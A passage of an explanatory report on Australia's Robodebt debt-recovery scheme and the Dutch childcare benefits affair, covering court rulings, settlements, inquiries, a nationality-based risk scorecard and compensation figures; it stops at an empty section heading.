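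With a hearing due in December, the government asked the Solicitor-General, its most senior legal adviser, for an opinion. The opinion, delivered on 24 September, confirmed that the scheme was unlawful. Leon later told the royal commission that Stuart Robert, the human services minister, had dismissed the advice, but Robert denied this, according to InDaily's *Morrison Govt minister denies dismissing advice that robodebt was illegal* (2023). Robert testified that he had already formed a personal view but had to defend cabinet's position until the formal advice came. He had received a brief on 11 June about Masterton's case and a possible ruling against the government, according to the royal commission's report, as quoted by the blog North Coast Voices.

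Averaging continued for another eight weeks, until an internal email on 19 November told Centrelink staff to stop raising debts from averages alone. Amato's lawyers had filed their written arguments a week earlier, and the hearing was two weeks away. The timing suggests that the approaching hearing influenced the decision more than the opinion did. The Canberra Times' *irrational government loses robodebt case in federal court* reports that the government conceded the main points in a letter to the court on Monday 25 November. On Wednesday 27 November the court made orders that both sides had agreed to.

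### What the court decided

The Federal Court declared, without a trial, that the demand for one person's debt was not valid. It did so in a consent order, which the parties agree between themselves, and the reasons attached to the order came from the parties' joint letter. Many accounts instead say that the court ruled against the whole scheme. The Australian Prime Minister's statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, for example, says Robodebt ended after the court "found that it was unlawful".

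Those reasons rule out any debt for which averaged tax data is the only evidence. They rest on the same point as Carney's tribunal ruling, that an average does not prove a debt. The earnings Amato had declared were also evidence against one, so no reasonable official could have concluded from the file that she owed a debt. Without a debt, there was no basis for the penalty or for taking her tax refund.

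Browne and Brumby-Rendell wrote that the case had "settled" the question for all such debts. In practice it had, because the government had given up defending them. But no judge had heard both sides, and the order did not require the government to repay anyone else. Almost five months later, Centrelink was still identifying the affected debts and freezing repayments on them. It had not announced whether it would refund the money.

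### The first class action

On the day of the internal email, the law firm Gordon Legal filed a class action, a case that a few named people bring on behalf of everyone with similar claims. The first named applicant was Katherine Prygodicz, whom Centrelink had twice pursued for more than A$14,000. The government could not end this case by cancelling one debt, because it covered hundreds of thousands of people, who wanted damages for distress as well as their money back.

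The lawyers argued that the government had unjustly enriched itself and had been negligent. They later claimed extra damages, alleging that it had known it was acting unlawfully. In 2020 the government decided to cancel all debts based wholly or partly on averaging, and that November it settled the class action. The settlement provided A$112 million, including legal costs, as interest on the money the government had taken, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. That is less than A$300 for each person who had paid.

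Justice Bernard Murphy approved the settlement on 11 June 2021. He called Robodebt a "shameful chapter" but was not convinced that the government had known from the start that it was unlawful. The New Daily's *‘Shameful chapter’: Court approves $1.2b Robodebt settlement* (2021) quotes his view that one should usually choose a "stuff-up" over a conspiracy as the explanation. His reading was fair on the evidence before him, but the applicants' lawyers had not seen many of the documents relevant to what officials knew.

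### The change of government and the royal commission

Those documents came out because the government changed. The Coalition parties, which had introduced Robodebt, stayed in power until they lost the May 2022 election to Labor, which had promised a royal commission. The Senate committee also called for one in its final report that month. On 18 August the new government appointed Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, to lead the commission. If the Coalition had won, the matter might well have ended with the 2021 settlement.

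The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme issued 180 notices for documents and 200 for information, and held 303 hours of hearings. Its budget was about A$30 million, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, Australia's banking regulator. The government waived its right to keep legal advice confidential, which allowed Justin Greggery, the commission's senior lawyer, to present the Solicitor-General's opinion as the first exhibit on the first day.

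Even so, the departments produced documents late. A week before the hearings began, Greggery wanted to postpone them because too much was still unknown. Holmes refused, telling him that an inquiry was not supposed to know everything in advance and that he should press witnesses for answers.

In her July 2023 report, Holmes found "dishonesty and collusion" to keep the scheme's lack of legal basis from coming to light, and rejected the idea that Robodebt was merely a blunder. She thought the government should have abandoned or drastically revised it at the beginning of 2017, when its unfairness and probable illegality had become apparent. According to the Attorney-General's Department, she criticised Christian Porter, then social services minister, who could not rationally have been satisfied that the scheme was legal and should at least have asked for any legal advice his department held.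 She also found that welfare fraud, which ministers had cited for years, was minuscule.

Robodebt also made a net loss of A$565 million. The government had expected to save A$4.7 billion, but the scheme saved A$406 million and cost A$971 million, according to AAP's *robodebt royal commission report to be handed down*.

Holmes did not recommend a compensation scheme, which she thought would be too complex to set up. SBS reports that she preferred a general increase in welfare payments. That would help people on low incomes but do little for former recipients who had since found work. Those who wanted compensation had to go back to court, where they could now use the commission's documents.

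### The anti-corruption investigation

A sealed chapter of the report named people for further investigation, including six whom Holmes referred to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. That agency opened on 1 July 2023, and the royal commission's deadline had been moved so that she could refer people to it.

In 2024 the agency declined to investigate, saying the royal commission had already fully aired the issues. Hundreds of people complained. The agency's inspector, an independent official who oversees it, found the decision flawed because the agency's head, Paul Brereton, had a conflict of interest involving one of the six people referred. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* reports that Geoffrey Nettle, a former High Court judge, reconsidered the referrals and decided that all six raised corruption issues that the agency should investigate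 in the public interest. The investigation began in April 2025 under a deputy commissioner, Kylie Kilgour, with hearings in private.

On 11 March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission published its findings that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It cleared Campbell, Musolino, Morrison and Catherine Halbert, another senior Social Services official.

Morrison's case shows how much an inquiry's findings depend on the question it set out to answer. Holmes had faulted him for not questioning the final cabinet paper. The anti-corruption body found that he was entitled to rely on his departments' advice, and blamed public servants for misleading cabinet. Their views of his reliance on officials are hard to reconcile, but the two bodies also applied different standards. Holmes was judging whether Morrison had met his responsibilities as a minister, which he could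 fail to do without being corrupt.

The agency did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors because it lacked enough admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. It can compel people to answer questions that might incriminate them, but prosecutors generally cannot use those answers against them. The agency could therefore use important admissions in its report that prosecutors could not use at a trial.

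The government published the sealed chapter the next day. The attorney-general, Michelle Rowland, told parliament that all investigations arising from the royal commission, including those by the police and the public service commissioner, were complete. In 2017 Centrelink took A$11,500 from Felicity de Somerville's bank account despite an agreed payment plan. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026) quotes her calling the lack of consequences "grossly disappointing but not surprising".

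### Reopening the settlement

On 23 September 2024 two members of the original class action, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, asked the Federal Court for permission to appeal against the 2021 settlement. They argued that the court would not have found the settlement fair if it had seen the royal commission's evidence. If they succeeded, the class could sue for misfeasance in public office. This requires proof that officials knowingly or recklessly exceeded their powers, and that they knew people would probably be harmed or recklessly ignored that risk.

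The government settled before the appeal was heard. After mediation in July 2025, it agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million without admitting liability: A$475 million in compensation, up to A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million to administer the payments. On 23 June 2026 the court set aside the 2021 approval and approved the new agreement. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Beach (2026) wrote that proving misfeasance by individual officials would have been difficult, though the case was stronger for the period after 2017. He thought that if the applicants had proved it, holding the government liable would have been "smooth sailing". No court has tested either point at trial. Even his statement that the debts lacked a legal basis relies on the government's "own confession".

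People can choose between a fixed payment and an individual assessment. Those who paid money they did not owe can take A$1,750 without further proof. Those who paid nothing, or who owed at least as much as they paid, can receive A$1,000 if they show the false debt caused them some other loss. An individual assessment can bring more, including up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness or another personal injury, but it requires medical evidence. The settlement also covers for the first time people who became mentally ill after someone close to them died, if a Robodebt contributed to the death.

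Only about 116,000 people, 34.4% of those eligible, registered by the original deadline. The first settlement had not required registration. One objector pointed out that poor or otherwise vulnerable people were unlikely to realise they now had to apply. Beach accepted that many might struggle with any official process, but considered registration justified because the new settlement was more complex. He did not take the low rate as a sign of either support for the settlement or opposition to it. Roughly two-thirds of those eligible will therefore receive nothing more, and any compensation left over goes back to the government.

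Reopening the case also depended on a commercial investor, Omni Bridgeway, which had spent about A$5.9 million on it. Beach accepted that probably no other funder would have taken the risk. The company asked for A$71.25 million of the compensation and he awarded it A$35 million. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, updated in October 2026, gives the expected dates as October 2026 to March 2027 for fixed payments and from mid-2028 for individual assessments, more than eight years after the scheme stopped.

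### How many people and how much money

Published figures for Robodebt vary widely, mostly because they count different groups.

| People | Whom the figure covers |
|---|---|
| 648,000 | Members of the class action in 2021 |
| 526,000 | People with debts in Carney's count |
| About 433,000 | People with debts based wholly or partly on averaging |
| About 381,000 | Those from whom the government recovered money |
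| 116,000 to 125,000 | People registered for the 2026 settlement |

Beach gives the most useful totals. The government raised unlawful debts of at least A$1.763 billion against about 433,000 people, and about 381,000 of them paid a total of A$751 million. The "almost 400,000" victims in news reports are generally the people who paid. The class action was larger because it included people who had received a letter, supplied their own income details and ended up with a debt that did not depend on averaging. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* lists them as a separate category that cannot claim compensation. Carney's 526,000, like the government's "more than 500,000 victims", probably includes some of these people, although Carney describes all the debts as unfounded. The higher registration figure, from The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement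 approved*, probably includes people who registered late.

The same article puts the cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That matches the sum of the unlawful debts and the two settlements:

A$1,763 million + A$112 million + A$548.5 million = A$2,423.5 million

But about A$1 billion of this was debts that the government cancelled before anyone had paid them, and another A$751 million was refunds of the recipients' own money. The A$1.2 billion in headlines about the first settlement also included A$863 million in refunds and interest, and the rest was presumably debts that the government agreed not to pursue. Beyond refunds, the government has paid or promised at most A$660.5 million, including fees for the lawyers, administrators and funder.

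## The Dutch childcare benefits affair: how parents came to owe everything back

Robodebt charged people for overpayments that had mostly never happened. Dutch parents often had a real problem in their files, such as a missing signature or an unpaid bill for a few hundred euros, but under the all-or-nothing rule they had to repay the whole year's benefit.

The benefit began in 2005. Parents who work or study pay a registered nursery or childminder, and the state covers part of the cost. The state's share ranges from 33.3% for families on high incomes to 96% for some on low incomes, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), and parents pay the rest. The tax authority paid the benefit in advance and settled the final amount later, and until 2011 its computer system could check claims only after payment, according to *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a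 Dutch House of Representatives committee that questioned ministers and officials under oath.

Accounts of the affair often merge four things: a strict reading of the law, mass checks on the customers of suspected childcare agencies, a label that stopped parents from repaying their debts in instalments, and a risk model. These four began at different times and did different kinds of damage.

### The all-or-nothing rule

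For example, if a year's childcare cost €12,000 and the benefit was €10,000, the parent had to pay the other €2,000. If the parent could prove payments of only €11,500 when the tax authority settled the account, the authority reclaimed the full €10,000 under the all-or-nothing rule.

A proportional rule would have kept the benefit at the same share of the costs that the parent could prove:

€11,500 × (€10,000 ÷ €12,000) = €9,583

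The parent would then have owed €417. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the parent owed 24 times as much for the same €500 gap, and had usually already spent the benefit on childcare.

The rule also hit poor families hardest, because they received the largest benefits. For €12,000 of childcare, a family on the 96% rate received €11,520 and a family on the lowest rate received about €4,000. If both lost the same receipt, the poorer family had to repay almost three times as much.

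Parliament had not explicitly chosen this rule. The Childcare Act tied the benefit to the parents' income and the cost of care. A second law, on means-tested benefits generally, made parents liable for the full amount that the authority reclaimed. Neither law specified what to do about a parent who had paid most of the bill. In 2004 the Council of State, which advises on bills and is also the highest administrative court, had recommended a hardship clause for extreme cases. The cabinet refused, in effect because exceptions would disrupt a system built for mass processing. Members of parliament drafted an amendment to add such a clause but never voted on it.

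In 2009, the tax authority was investigating childminding agencies that offered parents "free" childcare with no contribution of their own. It asked the State Advocate, the government's lawyer, whether it could set these parents' benefit at zero. He advised reducing the benefit and assessing each case individually, but called setting it at zero "arguable". The authority decided on zero that year without consulting ministers and sought the courts' approval. It later applied the same rule to parents who had only made clerical errors.

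### How the Council of State upheld the rule

The court approved this approach in rulings over several years. In July 2011 it ruled that a contract that left out the hourly price, the number of hours or the duration did not count, so the parent had no right to benefit. In 2013 it held that a parent who did not pay the contributions for 2008 and 2009 until that year had paid too late. It also rejected another argument that year, that full repayment caused a parent severe financial hardship.

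The court gave its fullest explanation on 8 June 2016. Dutch administrative law requires public bodies to weigh the harm a decision does against its purpose, but only where the law leaves them a choice. The court held that the benefit laws left the tax authority no choice. The tax authority had told the judges that it would be arbitrary to make an exception even for parents who could prove 95% of their costs.

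This reasoning treated two questions as one: how much benefit a parent was entitled to, and how much of an overpayment the parent had to return. The law clearly required parents to return all of an overpayment. But the whole benefit was an overpayment only if a parent who had paid part of the costs was entitled to nothing, and that was an interpretation of the law. In April 2019 the court refused to let the authority set a benefit at zero because of a €115.44 gap in costs of €11,891. On 23 October 2019 it abandoned the interpretation, holding that the wording of the Childcare Act allowed a partial benefit for partial payment and that the authority had to consider whether the consequences were disproportionate.

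Legal scholars disagree about whether the authority could have been milder before then. Professor Marseille told the parliamentary committee that the court would probably have accepted a proportional policy. Professor Zijlstra, who analysed the case law for the committee, thought the rulings had left almost no room for one. In 2009, however, no such rulings existed, and the State Advocate had recommended the milder course.

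The case of De Appelbloesem, one of the agencies offering free childcare, shows how the authority was constrained by the approval it had sought for full reclaims. In December 2012 the junior finance minister, Frans Weekers, agreed to a plan to reclaim only the contributions that the agency's customers had failed to pay. Two days after officials submitted the plan, the Council of State upheld a full reclaim in a similar case. Officials then advised Weekers that he had no legal alternative, and he accepted this. Tax officials revived the idea of partial reclaims in late 2014, but officials at the Ministry of Social Affairs, which was responsible for childcare policy, did not want to change the rules.

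### The group approach

In spring 2013 Dutch media exposed the "Bulgarian fraud", in which a gang brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected housing and healthcare benefits in their names. The scandal didn't involve childcare benefit, but it led to a wider campaign against fraud. The benefits department received €25 million a year for extra checks and had to recoup the money by cutting benefits it had awarded incorrectly, which gave it a financial reason to find errors.

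That summer the tax authority created a team, known by its Dutch initials as CAF, to pursue "facilitators", people who organised fraud for others. If the team suspected a childcare agency, the benefits department could stop payments to all the agency's customers and make each of them prove their entitlement. This reversed the burden of proof for hundreds of people at a time. A senior official described these customers as 80% bad and 20% good, but later admitted that he had no particular evidence for the figures. The head of the tax authority accepted the method anyway. In February 2014 managers lowered the threshold for stopping benefits from serious doubt to reasonable doubt.

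In the best-known case, CAF 11, the team followed up two tips from the municipal health service about a childminding agency called Dadim. On 10 April 2014, officials decided to stop the benefits of about 302 parents. They did not inspect the agency's records until late May, and after talks with investigators and prosecutors they concluded that there was no evidence of fraud there. But the checks on the parents continued, and officials demanded many documents and sent no reminders.

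The Ministry of Social Affairs used parents in a similar way. Its 2014 plan to drive bad childminding agencies out of business relied partly on stopping their customers' benefits. The ministry knew from the start that timesheets were missing in about 80% of cases, so checks were bound to find errors. The minister, Lodewijk Asscher, approved the plan and later testified that he had not realised it would work by demanding repayments from parents.

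### The label of intent or gross negligence

Parents who owed money could normally ask for a personal payment plan. They paid what they could afford for two years. The authority then asked for no more instalments, but for three more years it could deduct the remaining debt from their benefits and tax rebates. Officials refused such a plan if they thought the debt had probably arisen through intent or gross negligence. The parent then had to repay everything in 24 equal instalments, and anyone who fell behind could lose a car or a home. Parents labelled in this way could also be disqualified from debt counselling.

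For the parent in the example, repaying €10,000 in 24 instalments comes to €417 a month. A labelled parent would have paid that amount every month for two years, while a proportional rule would have reclaimed it only once.

In March 2020 the government reported that officials had applied the label to between 25,000 and 35,000 people from 2012 to 2019. One common reason was that a parent had reported the end of a childcare arrangement late. A later random check found the label unjustified by current standards in 94% of cases, because officials had not properly recorded a reason, had no clear evidence or had not told the parents the grounds. The authority could not justify the label in these cases, but some of the people may still have acted in bad faith.

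Amnesty International writes that the authority automatically labelled parents who owed more than €3,000, but the evidence for this is incomplete. A February 2016 memo proposed doing so as a quick way to deal with 7,000 requests for payment plans, but the Dutch House of Representatives committee could not establish what happened to the proposal. Officials confirmed in 2019 that they used some financial threshold, and that this was one reason the label fell mostly on people with childcare debts. The all-or-nothing rule could thus turn a small error into a large debt, and the size of the debt then counted against the parent.

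### What the risk model did

In 2013 the tax authority began using a machine-learning model to choose which applications officials should check by hand. The most detailed account is *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. The trained model was a scorecard that assigned points for several dozen indicators, such as the distance between a family's home and the childcare. Each month the software gave every application a risk score between 0 and 1, and officials received the 100 with the highest scores. In another account, the tax authority said that officials in principle checked every application above 0.8 and then those with the next-highest scores.

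The officials could not see which indicators had produced a score, so they could not have explained it to the parent. They could still hold back the payment and ask for documents.

The citizenship indicator recorded only whether the applicant was Dutch, so people with Dutch and another nationality counted as Dutch. Not being Dutch raised the score, but the head of the benefits department said it was never enough on its own to produce a high score. The tax authority said it had used the indicator since 2013, but the surviving scorecards and training records confirm its use only from March 2016 until October 2018, when the authority dropped it because it no longer helped to predict errors.

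The data protection authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. Foreign parents qualify for the benefit if they live in the Netherlands lawfully, so nationality is somewhat relevant to a claim. But the model had no indicator for lawful residence and treated all foreigners as a greater risk. The regulator concluded that less intrusive data would have served the purpose and that the unequal treatment was disproportionate. It later fined the finance minister €2.75 million over the handling of nationality data, Computable reports.

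Officials also searched by nationality without the model. In July 2013 an official asked for monthly counts of benefit applicants by nationality, to spot sudden increases. When staff received a tip about organised fraud, they looked up the nationalities of the people concerned. In one case, according to Amnesty International, an alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaians led to an investigation of all 6,047 applicants with Ghanaian nationality.

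### How much of the harm came from the algorithm

Amnesty International's press release *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) describes racial and ethnic discrimination as central to the model's design from the start. Amnesty's full report is more cautious. It calls the model a "small but important" part of the affair and does not attribute all the harm to discrimination. It still argues that nationality is a component of ethnicity, so scoring people by it is racial profiling. The Dutch government accepted that there had been discrimination by nationality but maintained that the regulator had not found discrimination by ethnicity or race.

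The parliamentary committee instead blamed legislators, the tax authority and the courts. The emphasis differs partly because Amnesty chose to write about the model, while parliament had left risk profiles based on nationality out of the committee's remit, since the data protection authority was already investigating them.

The debts were so large because of the law and the way officials and judges read it. The Council of State was already upholding full repayment in 2011, two years before the model came into use. Under a proportional rule, the parent in the example, even if selected by the model, would have had to find some paperwork and pay €417.

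The model also probably selected too few people to have caused most of the damage. The scheme served some 583,000 households. At 100 applications a month, the model would have sent officials about 1,200 a year, or roughly 7,000 over six years. That is far fewer than the number of people labelled, although the other account of the selection method allows for a higher figure. The tax authority also told the regulator that it did not use the model to choose CAF cases. Staff sometimes looked up risk scores, but only to add information to a tip they already had.

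The model had more influence on which parents came under suspicion, though here too officials did much of the selecting. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights compared parents of foreign and Dutch descent in a study described by Equinet, the European network of equality bodies. The institute calculated odds ratios by dividing the odds that a parent of foreign descent faced a given measure by the odds for a parent of Dutch descent. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference.

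| Measure | Odds ratio, 2014 | Odds ratio, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Selection by the risk model | 8.39 | 5.74 |
| Selection by a separate rule for high benefits and high risk | 5.60 | 3.52 |
| Investigation in a CAF case | 16.10 | Programme ended |
| Label of intent or gross negligence | 6.99 | 5.08 |

The largest gap was in the CAF cases, which began with tips and officials' suspicions. The comparisons do not adjust for income or type of childcare, so part of each gap may reflect the larger benefits that poorer families received. They are still evidence against the idea that biased software corrupted an otherwise fair office. The model made unequal suspicion routine and hard for parents to detect, but the repayment rule and the label caused most of the resulting harm.

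### The harm to families

Debts could easily reach tens of thousands of euros, according to Amnesty International. A 2012 memo on De Appelbloesem compared the typical sum to a normal annual salary. Some families went bankrupt or lost their homes, and some marriages broke up under the strain. Another internal memo put the unpaid claims against labelled people at €192 million for 2005 to 2012 alone.

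There is no exact count of the people affected, and the published figures measure different things. The most recent figures cited here come from *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives*, a Dutch News article on a second parliamentary inquiry, which reported in February 2024.

| Number | Whom it covers | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 to 35,000 | People labelled between 2012 and 2019 | Government, March 2020, cited by the Dutch House of Representatives |
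| 42,000 | Parents who had come forward as victims | Government, June 2021, cited by Amnesty International |
| About 70,000 | Children granted compensation | Press report, June 2021, cited by Amnesty International |
| Over 1,600 | Children of affected parents whom social workers removed from home | Dutch News, February 2024 |
| 11,000 | People who faced extra checks because of dual nationality | Tax authority, cited by Dutch News, February 2024 |

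The 42,000 parents had come forward themselves, and the authorities had not yet assessed all their cases. Statistics Netherlands found that about half of the people the government had recognised as victims were born abroad. Officials presumably singled out the 11,000 people with dual nationality through their own searches, since the risk model did not use second nationalities.

The figure for children removed from home is the hardest to interpret. It counts removals in families caught up in the affair. Some of those families may have had other serious problems, so the figure does not show how many of the children would have stayed at home if the tax authority had not pursued their parents.

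## The Dutch childcare benefits affair: from first reports to the cabinet's resignation

The affair came to light through parents who used Dadim, the childminding agency in the CAF 11 case. The tax authority had stopped their benefits in 2014. Many of them had the same lawyer, Eva González Pérez, whose husband ran the agency. Each parent knew only that their own payments had stopped and might have blamed their own paperwork, but González Pérez had dozens of files and could see that officials had treated a whole group the same way.

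In early March 2017 the Council of State ruled that the authority had broken the law in how it stopped these benefits. But it still upheld the all-or-nothing rule, so parents who successfully challenged the stop could still have to repay everything.

### The Palmen memo

In December 2016, a manager asked Sandra Palmen, who coordinated technical and legal advice in the benefits department, to look at the department's handling of CAF 11. On 10 March 2017, days after the ruling, she wrote a memo to the department's management team. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Aandachtspunten bij het PwC-rapport memo-Palmen* (2022), a report by two members of the House of Representatives, she concluded that the authority had acted reprehensibly. She advised it to change course entirely and compensate the parents through a settlement agreement, but the authority kept fighting them in court for years.

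The managers discussed the memo at an away day on 14 March and set up a working group to negotiate with González Pérez. Its members rejected a settlement because the parents would have had to give up their right to appeal and might have been entitled to more. They wanted to establish first what each parent was entitled to, and they needed documents to do that.

The consulting firm PwC later reconstructed the talks in an account, a draft of which is in the Dutch state's official publications, the Officiële bekendmakingen. At meetings in April and May 2017, officials offered to recalculate the benefit for every year in which a parent could prove entitlement. González Pérez objected that officials had left earlier documents unread, answered late and disputed what counted as proof. She wanted one arrangement for all her clients, with extra compensation, which the officials thought the law did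 not allow. One meeting broke down in an argument. The talks resumed in August and ended on 21 September, when she wrote that there was no point in meeting while officials kept asking for papers.

The officials' reasoning had some merit, since a recalculation could have given some parents more than a settlement. But a recalculation kept the reversed burden of proof in place after the highest administrative court had found the state at fault, and it required parents to produce paperwork that was by then several years old.

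Nobody has established how far up the hierarchy the memo went in 2017. In an internal email from October 2020, a manager wrote that the head of the tax authority and the junior finance minister of the time had agreed to the department's follow-up. None of the people PwC interviewed confirmed this, and the manager did not cooperate with PwC. The government has since accepted that acting on the memo at once could have prevented much of the misery.

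### The Ombudsman's report

The National Ombudsman began investigating CAF 11 in November 2016 and published a report on 232 families in August 2017, titled "No power play but fair play" in translation. The Ombudsman found that the authority had kept the families in an impossible position for a long time, causing serious financial trouble, and had taken far too long to handle their objections. The investigation did not uncover the memo, but the Ombudsman, like Palmen, recommended compensation.

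Ministers treated the report as the history of a single case. Eric Wiebes, then the junior finance minister, told parliament the following month that there was no evidence that parents had suffered unnecessarily. He later testified that this answer was idiotic, according to the Dutch House of Representatives. Officials told Menno Snel, who took over in October 2017, that the CAF 11 investigation had started for good reasons and that the department had changed its methods in 2016. The authority apologised only to parents who turned out to be entitled to the benefit and left it to them to claim damages, which Snel assumed settled the matter.

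The Ombudsman kept asking questions, and in February 2018 brought up the benefits department's label of "intent or gross negligence". The department responded by telling parents they could ask it to stop deducting old debts from their current childcare benefit, but it kept the label.

### Journalists and members of parliament

The newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws began reporting on the affair in 2018. In parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten pursued it through written questions and debates. Leijten belonged to the opposition Socialist Party, but Omtzigt was a Christian Democrat, as was the finance minister, Wopke Hoekstra, and their party was part of the governing coalition. Questions from a member of the governing majority are harder for a cabinet to dismiss as partisan.

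Parents who had used De Appelbloesem, the agency that had offered free childcare, wrote to Asscher, the social affairs minister, in December 2013 and June 2014 about the sums they had to repay, with no result. In May 2018 members of parliament asked about the label of intent or gross negligence but received only general answers. In August 2019 the Socialist Party presented a catalogue of parents' cases, which the media took up. The House's finance committee then demanded details about the label, and Snel learned for the first time how officials were applying it. People with the largest debts and the lowest incomes often had the label.

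Questions from *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws led the tax authority to re-examine the grounds for the CAF 11 investigation. On 4 June 2019 Snel and the head of the authority realised that the evidence had been too weak and that officials had wrongly treated the parents as potential fraudsters. A parliamentary inquiry later concluded that questions from the media and the House had led Snel to decide to compensate them, as the Ombudsman had recommended 22 months earlier.

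### The documents parliament did not get

Members of parliament had a constitutional right to information but could not check whether an answer was complete. The inquiry found that the House had repeatedly received incomplete, wrong or late information, and that officials had sometimes chosen what to disclose to achieve a legal or political result. Ministers also withheld papers to protect officials' personal policy views, a practice that had become known as the Rutte doctrine, after the prime minister, Mark Rutte. In late 2019, some parents who had asked the authority for their own files received pages that officials had almost completely blacked out.

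The Palmen memo stayed hidden through a long series of requests and investigations.

| Date | Request or investigation | What happened to the memo |
|---|---|---|
| August 2017 | National Ombudsman's report | It did not surface |
| November 2018 | Search for all documents on CAF 11 | Staff who supplied the papers knew of it but did not mention it |
| November 2019 | Freedom-of-information request | It fell within the request but stayed secret |
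| March 2020 | Government audit of who had received which documents | Investigators received it but left it out |
| March 2020 | Final report of the government's advisory committee | It did not surface |
| May 2020 | Timeline requested by the House | It was missing |
| Late 2020 | Parliamentary inquiry's demand for documents | The ministry did not supply it |

Omtzigt asked for Palmen's legal advice in a committee meeting on 15 October 2020. Alexandra van Huffelen, Snel's successor, sent it to the House five days later, according to a document in the Officiële bekendmakingen, but the most important parts were missing. The House received the full text only after someone read the advice out at a public hearing of the inquiry.

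The two members who reported on the memo in 2022 thought it extremely unlikely that so many people had overlooked it so many times, even allowing for poor record-keeping. One of them, Omtzigt, was not neutral. But the 2018 search is hard to explain as an accident, because some of the staff involved belonged to the group that was supposed to act on Palmen's advice.

Other omissions of the memo had bureaucratic explanations. In June 2019 officials mentioned it in a draft fact sheet for the ministry's leadership but later removed the reference, presumably because they had concluded that the memo had never reached the leadership. The auditors left it out because they thought it added nothing to what the leadership already knew. Investigations into what ministers and senior officials knew can easily miss a warning that stopped one level below them.

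### The Donner committee and the first payments

The cabinet had appointed an advisory committee on benefits in May 2019. Its chairman, Piet Hein Donner, was a former minister. He had headed the Council of State from 2012 to 2018, while its judges were upholding the all-or-nothing rule.

When Snel accepted in June that the CAF 11 parents deserved compensation, the ministry considered paying something at once but decided to wait for Donner's advice. Officials feared setting a precedent for others, not the cost of compensating this group, and the cabinet hoped that respected outsiders would win the parents' trust and shorten the debates in the House. Meanwhile, with Snel's knowledge and agreement, the tax authority continued to collect debts by force from parents in similar cases. He suspended collection in early November only because the House insisted.

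On 14 November 2019 the committee reported that the authority had shown institutional bias in its treatment of the CAF 11 parents. Snel had lost much of the House's confidence by then and resigned on 18 December. Six days later Hoekstra reported that 280 of the 287 CAF 11 parents had received compensation, more than two and a half years after Palmen recommended it. In March 2020 the Donner committee and the government's auditors found that the problems extended well beyond the CAF 11 case and that the rigid law was one of the causes.

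### "Unprecedented injustice"

In June 2020 the House voted to question those responsible under oath. An eight-member committee that included Leijten heard ministers, senior officials and other insiders from 16 to 26 November.

Several ministers testified that the tax authority had not told them what was going on. Wiebes and Frans Weekers, the junior finance minister until 2014, both spoke of a "layer of loam" that blocked information. The committee accepted that the ministers had not known everything but noted that they had not asked probing questions either. It also counted Rutte among those who had started the hard line on fraud, as chairman of a ministerial committee set up in 2013. Rutte conceded that the ministerial committee's emphasis on toughness might have made officials feel they could cross boundaries.

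The day after the last hearing, Van Huffelen sent the House the 2016 proposal to label everyone who owed more than €3,000.

The committee published *Unprecedented injustice* on 17 December 2020. It concluded that the cabinet, parliament, the tax authority and the administrative courts had all violated basic principles of the rule of law, and that for years the parents "never had a chance". The House had told the committee to finish before Christmas and had not asked it to examine parliament's own role, the conduct of junior officials or the compensation paid after November 2019.

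### What the resignation achieved

The cabinet resigned four weeks later. "If the system as a whole fails, we are all responsible," Rutte said in *Statement by Prime Minister Mark Rutte on the government’s resignation*.

Atlantic Sentinel's *Dutch Government Falls Over Child Benefits Scandal*, written by a member of Rutte's party, called the resignation "largely symbolic". An election was due on 17 March anyway, and the ministers stayed on as caretakers to deal with the coronavirus pandemic, except for Wiebes, by then economy minister, who left the government. Asscher had resigned as leader of the opposition Labour Party the day before the cabinet fell. Polls put Rutte's party at 26 to 28% of the vote, about twice as much as any rival. It won the election, and Rutte was sworn in as head of a new cabinet in January 2022.

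The opposing view is that the resignation made repairing the damage unavoidable. A government that has fallen over an injustice cannot easily return to arguing that most of the parents were frauds, and its successors would find it hard to abandon the compensation. On the day it resigned, the cabinet also sent parliament its response to the inquiry. Rijksoverheid's *Kamerbrief met reactie kabinet op rapport 'Ongekend onrecht'* lists among the attachments a decision to pay victims a flat sum quickly and to widen the compensation scheme. The flat sum was €30,000.

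The timing suggests that the inquiry's report did more than the resignation to help the victims. Ministers had drawn up the payments in response to the report, and they could have made them without stepping down. The all-or-nothing rule had already ended in 2019, and compensation for the first parents had begun that year. The resignation added a public admission of responsibility by the whole cabinet, which made it politically risky to appear stingy with the victims.

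### The second inquiry

Parliament examined its own part in the affair in a second inquiry, led by the Socialist MP Michiel van Nispen, which reported in February 2024. The inquiry found that members had voted for bad laws and had not tried to repair them. According to Dutch News, it also concluded that journalists and politicians had brought out the worst in each other, and that newspapers had copied one another's stories about the Bulgarian fraud of 2013 when the reality was far more nuanced.

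Journalists and members of parliament had therefore helped to create the conditions for the affair before some of them exposed it. In 2013 politicians responded to headlines about foreigners cheating the state by demanding stricter checks. By 2019 the headlines were about how parents had been treated. Publicity made ministers act both times, but it did not ensure that their decisions were good.

The inquiry also criticised the Council of State for upholding full repayment even after its disastrous consequences were known. The court had apologised to the parents in 2021. Van Nispen's committee warned that the patterns behind the affair were still there and that another scandal could happen at any moment.

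### Compensation in late 2026

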